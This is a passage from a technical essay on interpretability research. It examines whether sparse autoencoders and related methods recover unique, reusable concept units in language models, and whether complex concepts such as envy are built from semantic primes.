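The activation (3, 4) in the earlier example could be described exactly as WANT plus BAD or as malice alone, and the SAE returned malice because of its penalty, not because of the model. Statisticians call a decomposition identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, apart from trivial differences such as the order in which the components are listed. When many decompositions fit equally well, finding one does not show that the model uses it.

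More data help only if they distinguish between the competing decompositions. If every activation is a multiple of (3, 4), a million more of them won't help. A single activation of (3, 0), with WANT but no BAD, would help because the malice latent cannot reproduce it by itself.

### Same predictions, different coordinates

At a model's last layer, some of this ambiguity is unavoidable. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's output weights, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose we change the coordinates by adding the second number of every activation to the first. A matching change to the output weights cancels the effect:

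| | Original | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Weights for "are" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Weights for "is" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Scores for "are" and "is" | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| WANT direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| BAD direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Angle between WANT and BAD | 90° | 45° |

Multiplying any activation by any invertible matrix *A*, and the output weights by the transpose of *A*'s inverse, leaves every prediction unchanged.

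The change of coordinates preserves sums, so the activation is still 2 of WANT plus 1 of BAD. But it does not preserve lengths or angles, and SAEs depend on both. In the new coordinates, WANT and BAD have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so a researcher who matches latents at a threshold of 0.7 would count them as the same unit.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this freedom to change coordinates extends to all the earlier layers. That claim is less secure, because models usually rescale an activation by its length before the next layer uses it, and neurons apply a nonlinear function to particular coordinates. Most changes of coordinates inside the model would therefore alter its output. Researchers studying a single trained model can also use its weights as evidence about which directions later layers use.

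### A formal definition of an atom

Hu and colleagues, who presented their theory at the ICML conference in 2026, want a definition of a model's basic units that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. They replace the ordinary dot product of two directions *u* and *v* with

*u*ᵀ*S* *v*, where *S* = (*D* *D*ᵀ)⁻¹

and *D* is a table with one atom in each column. In the new coordinates above, *S* has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then 0, so WANT and BAD are at right angles again.

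This "atomic inner product" solves the problem of coordinates. But the formula would put any two independent directions at right angles, including WANT and malice if those were the columns of *D*, so it can't be used to choose between dictionaries when there are as many atoms as dimensions. With more atoms than dimensions, the atoms can't all be at right angles, so the definition only requires the product of any two different atoms to be close to zero. It also requires every activation to be a sum of at most *K* atoms. It does not require an atom to be indivisible or to mean anything.

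### When a description is unique

The theory's main guarantee concerns coherence, written μ, which is the largest overlap between any two atoms. If

μ < 1/(2*K* − 1),

no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most *K* atoms. For *K* = 10, the limit is 1/19, or about 0.053.

To see why, suppose that two different sets of 10 atoms added up to the same activation. Subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of up to 20 atoms that adds up to zero. Atoms that overlap little enough can't cancel out like this, because the squared length of any combination of up to 20 atoms is at least 1 − 19μ times the sum of its squared strengths. With μ at 0.05, that factor is 0.05, so the combination cannot be zero. With μ at 0.06, the factor is negative, so the bound no longer rules out cancellation.

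The pentagon of five concepts in two dimensions fails this test when two concepts are present, because its largest overlap is 0.81 and the limit for *K* = 2 is 0.33. This is the case in which WANT plus SAY looked exactly like a weak KNOW.

The guarantee takes the dictionary as given, however. It shows that an activation has only one description in terms of these atoms, not that these are the only possible atoms. The network with three colours and three shapes makes the difference clear:

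| | Six basic units | Nine composite units |
|---|---|---|
| Units used per activation (*K*) | 2 | 1 |
| Limit on coherence | 0.33 | 1 |
| Actual coherence | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction | exact | exact |

Both dictionaries satisfy the condition, and both reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly. The theorem cannot say which of them the network uses.

Hu and colleagues also prove that an SAE can recover the atoms if its latents switch on only above a threshold. They set the decoder equal to the true atoms and show that the SAE then reproduces the activations. This proves that a correct solution exists, but not that training will find it or that a different dictionary would do worse.

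### The reported scores

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured faithfulness as *R*², the share of the variation in activations that a set of units reproduces. For stability they used *q*\*, which relaxes the condition on coherence by ignoring a small fraction of the most overlapping pairs of atoms and the same fraction of the activations that use the most atoms. *q*\* is the largest share of each that they can keep while still meeting the limit.

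| Units | Faithfulness (*R*²) | Stability (*q*\*) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Latents of published SAEs | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Atoms | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Neurons are perfectly faithful because their values are the entries of the activation itself. Their low stability is misleading, since an activation can be described in terms of its own entries in only one way. The stability condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so failing it doesn't show that a decomposition isn't unique.

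The comparison with published SAEs is also uneven, because their developers trained them on running text, while Hu and colleagues tested them on the names of people, places and products. Hu and colleagues say they do not use this comparison to show that their own SAEs perform better. Their appendix includes a fairer baseline, in which ordinary ReLU SAEs for layers 5 to 13 of Gemma 2 2B reached an *R*² of 91 to 97%, with *q*\* between 42 and 83%. The threshold still helps against this baseline, but the gap in faithfulness is much smaller.

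Passing *q*\* does not guarantee uniqueness either. If a dictionary of 36,864 atoms contained every atom twice, no activation would have a unique description, because either copy of an atom could be used. Yet only one pair of atoms in 36,863 would be identical, so *q*\* could still be above 99.99%.

Low overlap is also easy to get in a large space. In 9,216 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.01, far below the limit of 0.053 for ten active atoms. The atomic inner product doesn't make the test harder, because *S* comes from the dictionary under test. If a dictionary has four times as many atoms as dimensions, and all its atoms have equal length under this product, the formula alone guarantees a typical overlap of about 0.009. The hard part of the test is therefore reconstructing activations from only a few atoms.

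### More atoms than activations

Even that part is easy if the dictionary is large enough relative to its data. Hu and colleagues gave their SAEs four times as many atoms as the activations have dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, that is 4 × 9,216 = 36,864 atoms, which is consistent with the appendix, where atom numbers go as high as 36,035. The main experiments used 20,391 training activations per layer, one for each name, or only about 0.55 per atom.

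A dictionary of that size could give every name its own atom and have more than 16,000 left over. Each activation would need only one atom, and reconstruction would be perfect. The limit on coherence would be 1, which any set of distinct directions satisfies. This lookup table would score 100% on both measures, even though none of its atoms would represent structure shared between names.

The trained SAEs did not do exactly this. In a comparison of three sources of training data, they used between 8 and 10 atoms per activation on average. At that rate, each atom would be active for about five names. The appendix lists the atoms for "Beijing" in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, and the six from layer 4 are a mixed collection:

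| Atom | Names that activate it |
|---|---|
| 33322 | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Wuhan and four other Chinese cities |
| 15601 | Beijing, Oslo, Paris, Tokyo and 18 other cities |
| 25755 | Beijing, Stockholm, Helsinki, Minneapolis, Minecraft, Copenhagen, Nairobi |
| 11098 | Beijing, Jakarta |
| 1578 | Beijing, Cadbury |
| 11158 | Beijing |

The first two atoms are clearly general, while the last two look more like corrections that help reconstruct one particular name. The test would have been much more informative if it had measured how well the atoms reconstructed names left out of training. The paper reports no such measurement and no comparison between training runs. The conference's lay summary of *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* describes a good atom as one that stays clear when the model processes different text, but *q*\* is calculated from one dictionary and one set of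 activations.

Another useful control would be to train the same SAE on random vectors with the same overall spread as the real activations. If *R*² were again near 99.9%, the score would reflect the size of the dictionary and not the model. The paper's additional tests on Wikipedia and mathematics problems also gave an *R*² above 99.8%, but they do not rule this out because they kept the amount of data the same.

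Hu and colleagues found that reconstructing more names takes a larger dictionary, in tests with up to 73,728 activations. The required size grew more slowly than the data, so names seem to share atoms, but a closed inventory of primitives should stop growing. Names are a poor place to look for NSM's primes, though, because each one involves new facts, and a name such as "Suzuki GSX-R750" would not be expected to contain WANT or BECAUSE.

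### Do two training runs agree?

If the data and the training objective determined a single dictionary, SAEs that start from different random weights should learn it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the starting weights.

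They then paired the latents one to one to maximize the average similarity between partners. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder weights or decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both. By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For two SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

These matches are closer than chance would produce. Among 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions, the nearest one to a given direction would have a dot product with it of only about 0.16. Training therefore finds some of the same directions repeatedly, but most of each dictionary depends on the starting weights. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

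Some of the unmatched latents had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the latent is active. The latent's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A convincing description is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same latent.

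Agreement fell as the dictionaries grew, though one would expect it to rise if larger SAEs were converging on a complete inventory. It also fell when more latents could be active at once. This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' theory, in which too tight a limit on active latents causes much of the instability between dictionaries of different sizes. The two may be compatible, since Peng and colleagues studied whole-text embeddings and Paulo and Belrose studied one layer of a small language model. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, which makes much the same case as Peng and colleagues, reports that SAEs trained on different data also recover shared features. Nobody appears to have compared seeds on the two kinds of model with matched settings.

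Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. In GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even with the same number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which over 90% of latents matched, but those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. One of the earlier studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), described its training as robust after trying two seeds.

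High agreement between SAEs would not prove that the model uses the units they share. Two SAEs trained with the same penalty share its bias towards composition and absorption, so they may agree only because the method's biases are strong. Disagreement does show that the method does not produce a unique decomposition.

### Unstable latents in a stable space

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offer a more hopeful interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

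The higher figure is consistent with Paulo and Belrose, who also found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions and let several latents share a match, but both teams report that the matching rule makes little difference.

The unstable latents were individually less important. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate. In the automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones.

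This is encouraging for a search for primitives, because a concept that helps to build thousands of others should be common and important, and therefore among the stable latents. Instability among latents for rare word fragments is not evidence against WANT being a primitive. But stability does not narrow the search much. If the average latent recurs in 75% of runs, at least half of the latents, or 8,192, must recur in at least half the runs.

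Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents occupy a similar region of activation space in every run. GPT-2 small's circle of weekdays, which needs a plane, shows how this could happen. One SAE might cover that plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. No direction in the first set has a dot product above 0.5 with any in the second, so none would match, even though both SAEs found the same plane. The plane would then be the repeatable unit, and neither set of directions would be more correct than the other.

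It is less clear how much of the instability this explains. By the paper's measure, the unstable latents span about 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A region that large would contain roughly 60% of a random direction's squared length. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE did almost equally well on another. This is better evidence and suggests that the region is real, but the region is too big to treat as one concept, as the circle of weekdays can be.

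The researchers next pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most stable ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. An SAE can therefore be both stable and accurate, though selecting stable latents guarantees much of the stability. Gerasimov and colleagues list other remedies, including training the SAE on text generated by the language model itself and arranging latents in nested groups, both of which reportedly improve agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, so features still need to be compared between seeds even when reconstruction is good.

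### What an untrained model can pass

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs trained on the activations of real models with SAEs trained on those of randomly initialised transformers. Both produced latents with plausible automatic descriptions, and the usual scores did not separate the two kinds of model. Since a transformer with random weights has not learned any concepts, a high score on these measures is not evidence of learned concepts.

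An SAE trained on a random network can still learn latents that are easy to label, because the text itself has structure. A random network gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can learn a latent that is active only on the word *want*, and the describing model will label it correctly. Random attention also blends the vectors of nearby tokens, so a latent could respond to passages full of cooking words even though the network has learned nothing about cooking.

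The result undermines the description score as evidence but does not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Two models can get the same score for different reasons. Nothing in an untrained model would make the vectors for *wanted*, *hoped* and *wished* similar, so a latent that responds to all three in neutral contexts would be hard to explain without learning. Reuse is therefore a better test here than label quality. A researcher who claims to have found WANT should repeat every step on the same architecture with random weights, including the test on words such as *envious* that do not contain the word *want*.

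The same control would strengthen comparisons between seeds. If two SAEs shared 42% of their latents on a trained Pythia 160M and 40% on an untrained copy, nearly all the agreement would reflect the text and the architecture. If they shared only 5% on the untrained copy, the agreement on the trained model would be much better evidence of learned structure.

### Starting from concepts instead of directions

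The work described so far assumes that concepts are directions and examines whether an SAE can find them. *Concept Component Analysis* (ConCA; Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from how models learn and tries to derive what their activations should contain. It assumes that hidden concepts produce all text. Each concept is a variable with a few possible values, such as past or present for tense. Together, the concepts *z* determine the context *x* and the next token *y*.

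A model that predicts perfectly must have an activation *f*(*x*) that gives the right odds between any two tokens. If *g*(*y*) is the output weight vector for token *y*, then

*f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₀)) = log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₀ | *x*).

The odds depend on which concepts the context suggests. Liu and colleagues show that, under three conditions, the activation is approximately

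*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* · [log *p*(*z*₁ | *x*), log *p*(*z*₂ | *x*), …] + *b*.

Each activation is a weighted sum of the concepts' log-probabilities, plus a constant. The log-probability of WANT is −0.01 when the context makes it 99% likely and −4.61 when the context makes it 1% likely. ConCA is designed to recover these log-probabilities from the activations. A log-probability near zero means that a concept is present, whereas a zero in an SAE means that a latent is inactive. ConCA therefore applies its sparsity penalty to the probabilities instead of their logarithms.

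The first condition is that the vocabulary contains enough different tokens to determine every dimension of the activation. Real vocabularies almost certainly meet it. The second is that the context leaves almost no doubt about any of the concepts. This is a strong condition, since the opening words of a sentence often leave its topic and tone uncertain.

The third condition is the biggest problem for semantic primes. It requires that knowing the next token but not the context barely changes the probabilities of the different combinations of concepts. The measure of this change is total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If WANT is present in 90% of cases where the next word is *envious* and 20% where it is *broken*, the distance between the two words' distributions is at least 0.7, however little they differ on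 other concepts. The theorem requires this distance to shrink towards zero as the context becomes more informative. Liu and colleagues defend the condition on the grounds that each token involves only a few concepts, but a large difference in one concept is enough to violate it. If primes are part of the meanings of words, words will often differ this much.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the formula might still be roughly right when they don't hold. Liu and colleagues tested 12 versions of ConCA on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and reported advantages over SAEs, including on a task that covered 113 datasets. Such results can show that ConCA is useful but can't confirm the assumption that a fixed set of hidden concepts generated the text.

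The formula also leaves the original ambiguity unresolved, because many combinations of mixing weights and concept probabilities produce the same activations, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions. Liu and colleagues use sparsity to choose between them, but acknowledge that with limited data several sparse solutions may fit equally well, including some that are meaningless. Their definition allows concepts of any complexity and lets them depend on one another in any way. A perfect unmixing could therefore return one variable for envy and another for wanting without showing whether the model builds envy from wanting.

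## Are complex concepts built from simpler ones inside the model?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether human concepts such as envy have parts. The three main positions lead to different expectations about activations in language models, so experiments on these models are relevant to the dispute.

### Three pictures of meaning

Katz, Schank and the NSM researchers hold a decompositional view, in which a complex concept consists of simpler ones. Atomists, including Jerry Fodor, who once held this view, deny it. For Fodor, *envious* has its meaning independently of *want*, and someone could have either concept without the other. Holists think that a word's meaning lies in its relations to all or many of the other words in the language. Grindrod (2026) defends holism in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* as the picture of meaning that language models suggest,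 but doesn't claim that it must be true of people.

Suppose that a researcher has found a direction for WANT in some model. The three views differ on what she should see next:

| View | The activation at *envious* | If she removes WANT everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | A combination of shared directions, including WANT | *Envious*, *lied* and *watched* all lose the same part |
| Atomism | A direction of its own | *Envious* keeps its meaning |
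| Holism | A position close to *jealous* and far from *broken* | Many words shift, those nearest to *want* the most |

In practice the views are harder to separate, because shared parts also create relations between words. If *lied* is WANT + SAY + BAD and *envious* is WANT + FEEL + BAD, with all the directions at right angles, the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.67. Rotating the whole space would change the coordinates but leave every similarity the same, so we can't tell from similarities alone which directions the model uses, or whether it has any preferred directions.

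Fodor and Ernest Lepore's objection to holism was that two words may be close in one space and far apart in another, and nothing determines which space is right. Grindrod and two co-authors replied that researchers should compare a word's nearest neighbours instead of its coordinates. If the words closest to *envious* are *jealous*, *resentful* and *bitter* in both a 300-dimensional space and a 4,096-dimensional one, then *envious* has the same meaning in both.

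### Eight million combinations in 65 dimensions

A list of 65 primes may look too short to build a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. But the number of different sets of five primes is

(65 × 64 × 63 × 62 × 61) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 8,259,888.

Even sets of three would be enough for the Longman dictionary, giving 43,680 sets for its 31,026 words. A small inventory can therefore produce enough combinations, but this doesn't show that the right meanings are among them. Most sets, such as the one containing TWO, BELOW, DIE, MAYBE and WORDS, probably match no word in any language.

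A calculation about dimensions is more useful because it gives a prediction that can be tested. Gemma 2 2B passes 2,304 numbers per token from one layer to the next. (The 9,216 dimensions in the experiment on atoms belonged to the neurons inside a layer.) If every word meaning is a sum of prime directions, whatever their strengths, all word meanings lie in a space of at most 65 dimensions, or 2.8% of the 2,304 available. All eight million combinations would still fit in that space as separate points.

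To test this, researchers could average each word's activations over many sentences, for several thousand words, and subtract the overall mean. They would also have to remove whatever spelling, frequency and grammar can predict, because a theory of meaning does not have to explain those. They could then measure how much of the remaining variance the 65 directions explain. If the variance were spread evenly, any 65 directions would explain 2.8% of it. Real activations are uneven, so the test also needs an upper limit, which is the share explained by the first 65 principal components, since no other 65 directions can explain more. If that share were 70%, no list of 65 primes could explain more, and researchers could reject the strict linear theory without locating any primes.

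*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) came close to this test in an earlier study of the directions of about 16,000 SAE latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The variance along the *k*th principal component fell roughly in proportion to *k*^−0.47. At that rate, the 65th component has 14% as much variance as the first, and the 100th still has 11%. If 65 directions were enough to build all the others, the variance would drop to almost nothing after the 65th, but this smooth curve has no such drop. However, these latents cover code, mathematics and much else besides word meanings, so the result is stronger evidence against 65 basic units for the whole model than against 65 for ordinary vocabulary.

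### Who did what to whom

Both calculations treat an explication as an unordered set of primes, but NSM's explications are sentences. "Tom lied to Ann" and "Ann lied to Tom" contain the same concepts, so a plain sum of their directions gives the same activation for both. Keeping track of which concept fills which role is called binding.

One way to do it is to multiply roles by the concepts that fill them. Let the liar's role be (1, 0), the victim's role (0, 1), Tom (1, 0) and Ann (0, 1). Multiplying each number of a role by each number of a person gives four numbers, and adding the results for the two people keeps the sentences apart:

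| Sentence | Plain sum of Tom and Ann | Sum with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Tom lied to Ann | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Ann lied to Tom | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

Representing roles as well as primes takes more dimensions. With ten roles, 65 primes could need 650 dimensions, which is 28% of the dimensions in Gemma 2 2B. A version of NSM that includes roles therefore makes a weaker prediction about variance than one that only sums the primes.

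A language model also has a separate activation for each token, so it can link concepts without packing them all into one vector. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes three probes that Feng and colleagues trained on sentences about who lives where. One finds names, another finds countries, and the third matches each name with its country. The third probe works because the activations of linked words share values in a small "binding subspace", as if *Greg* and *Italy* had the same tag. Chalmers finds the method suggestive but far from open-ended, since the researchers have to specify the kinds of concept in advance.

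Tags between tokens do not solve the problem for roles within a single word's meaning. If NSM is right, the meaning of *lied* includes X wanting Y to think something. The explications of *lend* and *borrow*, or *teach* and *learn*, presumably use nearly the same primes in different arrangements, so a plain sum of the primes would give both words in each pair nearly the same activation. A researcher could subtract the activation for *borrow* from that for *lend*, and *learn* from *teach*, and check whether the differences point the same way across many such pairs. If they did, the model would have something like a reusable direction for exchanging roles.

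SAEs reconstruct activations by adding directions, so they test a simpler theory than NSM, one that includes NSM's vocabulary but not its grammar. If researchers found no latents for the primes, the model might still be combining primes through roles. An SAE might then have one latent for "someone did something bad to me" and another for "I did something bad to someone", and a researcher could easily mistake these for two unrelated concepts.

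### Kinds within kinds

If the concept *dog* contains the concept *animal*, a model's activation at the word "dog" should contain its representation of *animal*. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) looked for such relations in two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers used hierarchies of places, research topics, people, organisations and living things, and for each model kept only the relations it got right in a multiple-choice test.

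Given a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they took the activation *s* at *Osaka* and the later activation *o* for *Japan*, and approximated the model's computation between them as

*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.

The matrix *W* records how small changes in *s* affect *o*, averaged over many examples. Solving the equation for *s* when *o* is *Japan* gives the direction that the activation of a Japanese place should have. Sakata and colleagues fitted a separate *W* for each level of each hierarchy and tested it on branches left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

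They then chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. In a second test, they subtracted the direction for the true parent, added the direction for another, and checked whether the model now preferred the new answer. The baseline direction for each parent was simply the average activation of its members. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Hierarchy | Correct parent | Baseline | Successful edits | Baseline |
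|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68 | 41 | 67 | 42 |
| Research topics | 52 | 29 | 35 | 5 |
| People | 89 | 47 | 65 | 10 |
| Organisations | 93 | 35 | 57 | 7 |
| Living things | 72 | 44 | 57 | 18 |

These results are hard to explain if every place has an unrelated direction and the model stores its country as a separate fact, because a map learned from European cities would then not be expected to work for Osaka. But the results do not show that a child concept's activation contains its parent's. In one example, the method correctly placed dolphins among cetaceans but then placed cetaceans among fish. That would be strange if the concept of a cetacean included the concept of a mammal, particularly as Llama had passed the multiple-choice test.

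NSM's prime KIND should work the same way for birds and for boxers. Sakata and colleagues tested something similar by training a map on one hierarchy and using it on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps often still identified the right parent, but edits succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of hierarchies almost never. The information that influences Llama's answers seems to depend on the subject. This is evidence against a single reusable KIND, although only some of the pairs are a fair test, because some hierarchies use other relations, such as Osaka being part of Japan.

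The maps worked best when limited to between 150 and 250 dimensions. That is well above 65, but many of those dimensions must distinguish one parent from another, and the third level of the places hierarchy alone has 263 entries. The researchers also could not always change a hierarchy that they could read. On the examples that all four models answered correctly, Qwen3 14B identified the right parent for 80% of living things, but only 12% of edits worked.

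Sakata and colleagues also compared the overall shapes of the hierarchies in Llama 3.1 8B, using a measure that doesn't require matching individual concepts. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and a set of ordinary nouns. They conclude that the model organises different hierarchies in a similar way. But the hierarchies' points had passed through the fitted maps, while the nouns' points were raw activations, so this processing could account for some of the difference. It would be fairer to compare against the same hierarchies with their parents shuffled, also passed through the maps.

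### Concepts as bundles of attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that a model represents a concept as a combination of attributes, much like a dictionary definition. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction in activation space and a threshold along that direction, which together divide the space in two. The concept "bird" is the region where "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" all exceed their thresholds. More specific concepts add conditions, so "eagle" is a smaller region inside "bird" where "can hunt" also exceeds its threshold.

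Xiong tested this on WordNet concepts in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o chose the attributes and decided which concepts had them. Xiong then found the direction that best separated the concepts with an attribute from those without it. To predict whether one concept was a kind of another, Xiong checked how strongly the first had the attributes that were prominent in the second. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B combine false alarms and misses, and 100 is perfect:

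| Subject | Attributes | Kind-of relations | Kind-of relations, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Random directions scored 45 to 50 on attributes. For kind-of relations, the simpler method, which used averages instead of separating directions, did clearly worse in Llama but better on plants in Mistral 7B (60.5 versus 57.1).

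Xiong also proves that these directions and thresholds produce a lattice, a structure in which any set of concepts has a most specific category that covers them all and a most general one that falls under them all. But the proof works for any table of objects and attributes, even one filled in at random, so only the scores provide evidence about the models.

The scores leave it unclear which concepts come first. "Has feathers" and "is a bird" apply to almost the same animals, so a direction for feathers may be a direction for birds. The model could build *bird* from its attributes, or it could start with an undivided concept of a bird and use it to infer feathers. Some of Xiong's examples also don't fit the theory. The overlap of *horse* and *zebra* should contain only animals that are both, but the method returned *pony*, *stallion* and *foal*. These look more like words similar to *horse*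 than the intersection of two regions.

The attributes are not primitives either. "Can fly" contains at least two concepts, and GPT-4o chose a separate list for each subject. A closer test of NSM would use the same 65 attributes for animals, events and cognition, and compare the scores with those for matched lists of other words.

### What context does to a concept

Grindrod suggests that, on a decompositional view, the model could represent the toy lion in "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday" by removing *ferocious* and *dangerous* from the activation at *lion* and adding *cuddly* and *soft*.

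In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how context changes the representations of concepts in 23 models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into five others that asked about things like a concept's category, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. For each word, they subtracted the activation in the neutral prompt from the activation in each of the others.

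These shifts varied from word to word. Their first principal component accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates. But they also measured the shifts' spread around their average direction, which corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. Roughly 40 to 60% of a typical shift's squared length therefore lies along a common direction. The 7 to 15% presumably describes the variation left after subtracting the average shift, a normal step in principal component analysis.

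If a question about feelings added FEEL to every word, it would produce a common shift, but the wording of the prompt could also cause one. The variation around that shift fits decomposition too, since a toy lion and a toy car would lose different parts. To support decomposition, researchers would need to show that a few reusable directions account for the variation, which Hu and colleagues did not test. They found that the shifts of concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than those of abstract words, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41 in four models.

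Their evidence on relations is more favourable to holism. They computed the similarities between all pairs of words in each model, then measured how well the similarities in different models agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at matching depths. They also used relations between shifts in Qwen2.5 7B to predict shifts in other models. To predict how *lion* would move in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they would find the words whose shifts most resembled *lion*'s in Qwen, then average those words' shifts in Llama. These predictions clearly beat random ones. However, two models that built their concepts from the same parts would also agree in this way, and the comparison is designed to ignore rotations.

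### Parallelograms and circles

If complex concepts are built from simpler ones, their representations should also form regular shapes. For example, if *king* and *queen* differ by the same part as *man* and *woman*, the representations of the four words form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues searched for such shapes among the latents of Gemma 2 2B by grouping pairs of latents with similar differences, and at first found mostly noise.

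They then found that the main difference between pairs in the activations of an early layer was word length. *Austria*, *Vienna*, *Switzerland* and *Bern* should form a regular shape, since two are countries and two are their capitals, but *Switzerland* is much longer than the other words. The shapes became much clearer after they removed directions like the one for word length. But their method used the known relations to choose which directions to remove, so it was bound to improve the fit to some extent. Testing new pairs would show how much of the improvement was real.

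On a larger scale, latents that tend to be active in the same documents also point in similar directions. For example, latents for code and mathematics form their own region. This gives some support to the idea that nearby latents are related, but a region for mathematical texts isn't part of any word's meaning.

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) argues that some features need several dimensions. Its best-known example is the circle of weekdays. If the seven days are evenly spaced and Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is about 51 degrees away, at (0.62, 0.78). Neither coordinate represents anything by itself, because the two cannot vary independently while every day stays on the circle, and the axes could be rotated without making the description any worse.

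If a primitive can be a plane instead of a line, 65 primitives could occupy 130 dimensions or more, which matters for the limit of 65 dimensions. The weekdays are also a good case for holism, at least on a small scale, because Tuesday differs from Thursday only in its position relative to the other days, not in having a part that Thursday lacks.

### Do latents look like parts of meanings?

An SAE reconstructs an activation by adding latents together, but Grindrod argues that this doesn't show the latents are parts of the meaning. In Grindrod's analogy, every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper, and each sheet is cut into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and they can be recombined to produce other words, but none of them is part of a word's meaning.

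Grindrod then looks at actual latents, starting with a case chosen to favour decomposition. For the word *growing* in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator is "growing grim about the mouth", an SAE for Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model has only four noticeably active latents:

| The latent responds to | Activity, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| Forms of *grow* | 45% |
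| Words that often precede *me*, *my* or *myself* | 15% |
| Words ending in *-ing* | 12% |
| Verbs about the body | 8% |

The latents fit the sentence well, but the first one already contains nearly the whole meaning of the word. The others describe its form and its surroundings. An NSM analysis would use something like HAPPEN, AFTER, BIG and MORE.

Grindrod also lists 25 randomly chosen latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, including ones for references to salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, video compression standards and pilots' credentials. A list of 25 latents from Matryoshka SAEs, which should favour general concepts, is not much more promising. The five from the most general group respond to forms of *to be*, words that suggest connections or similarities, databases, mathematical notation and errors in a kind of code compilation. The first two are close to items on the NSM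 list, but the other three are very different from anything on it.

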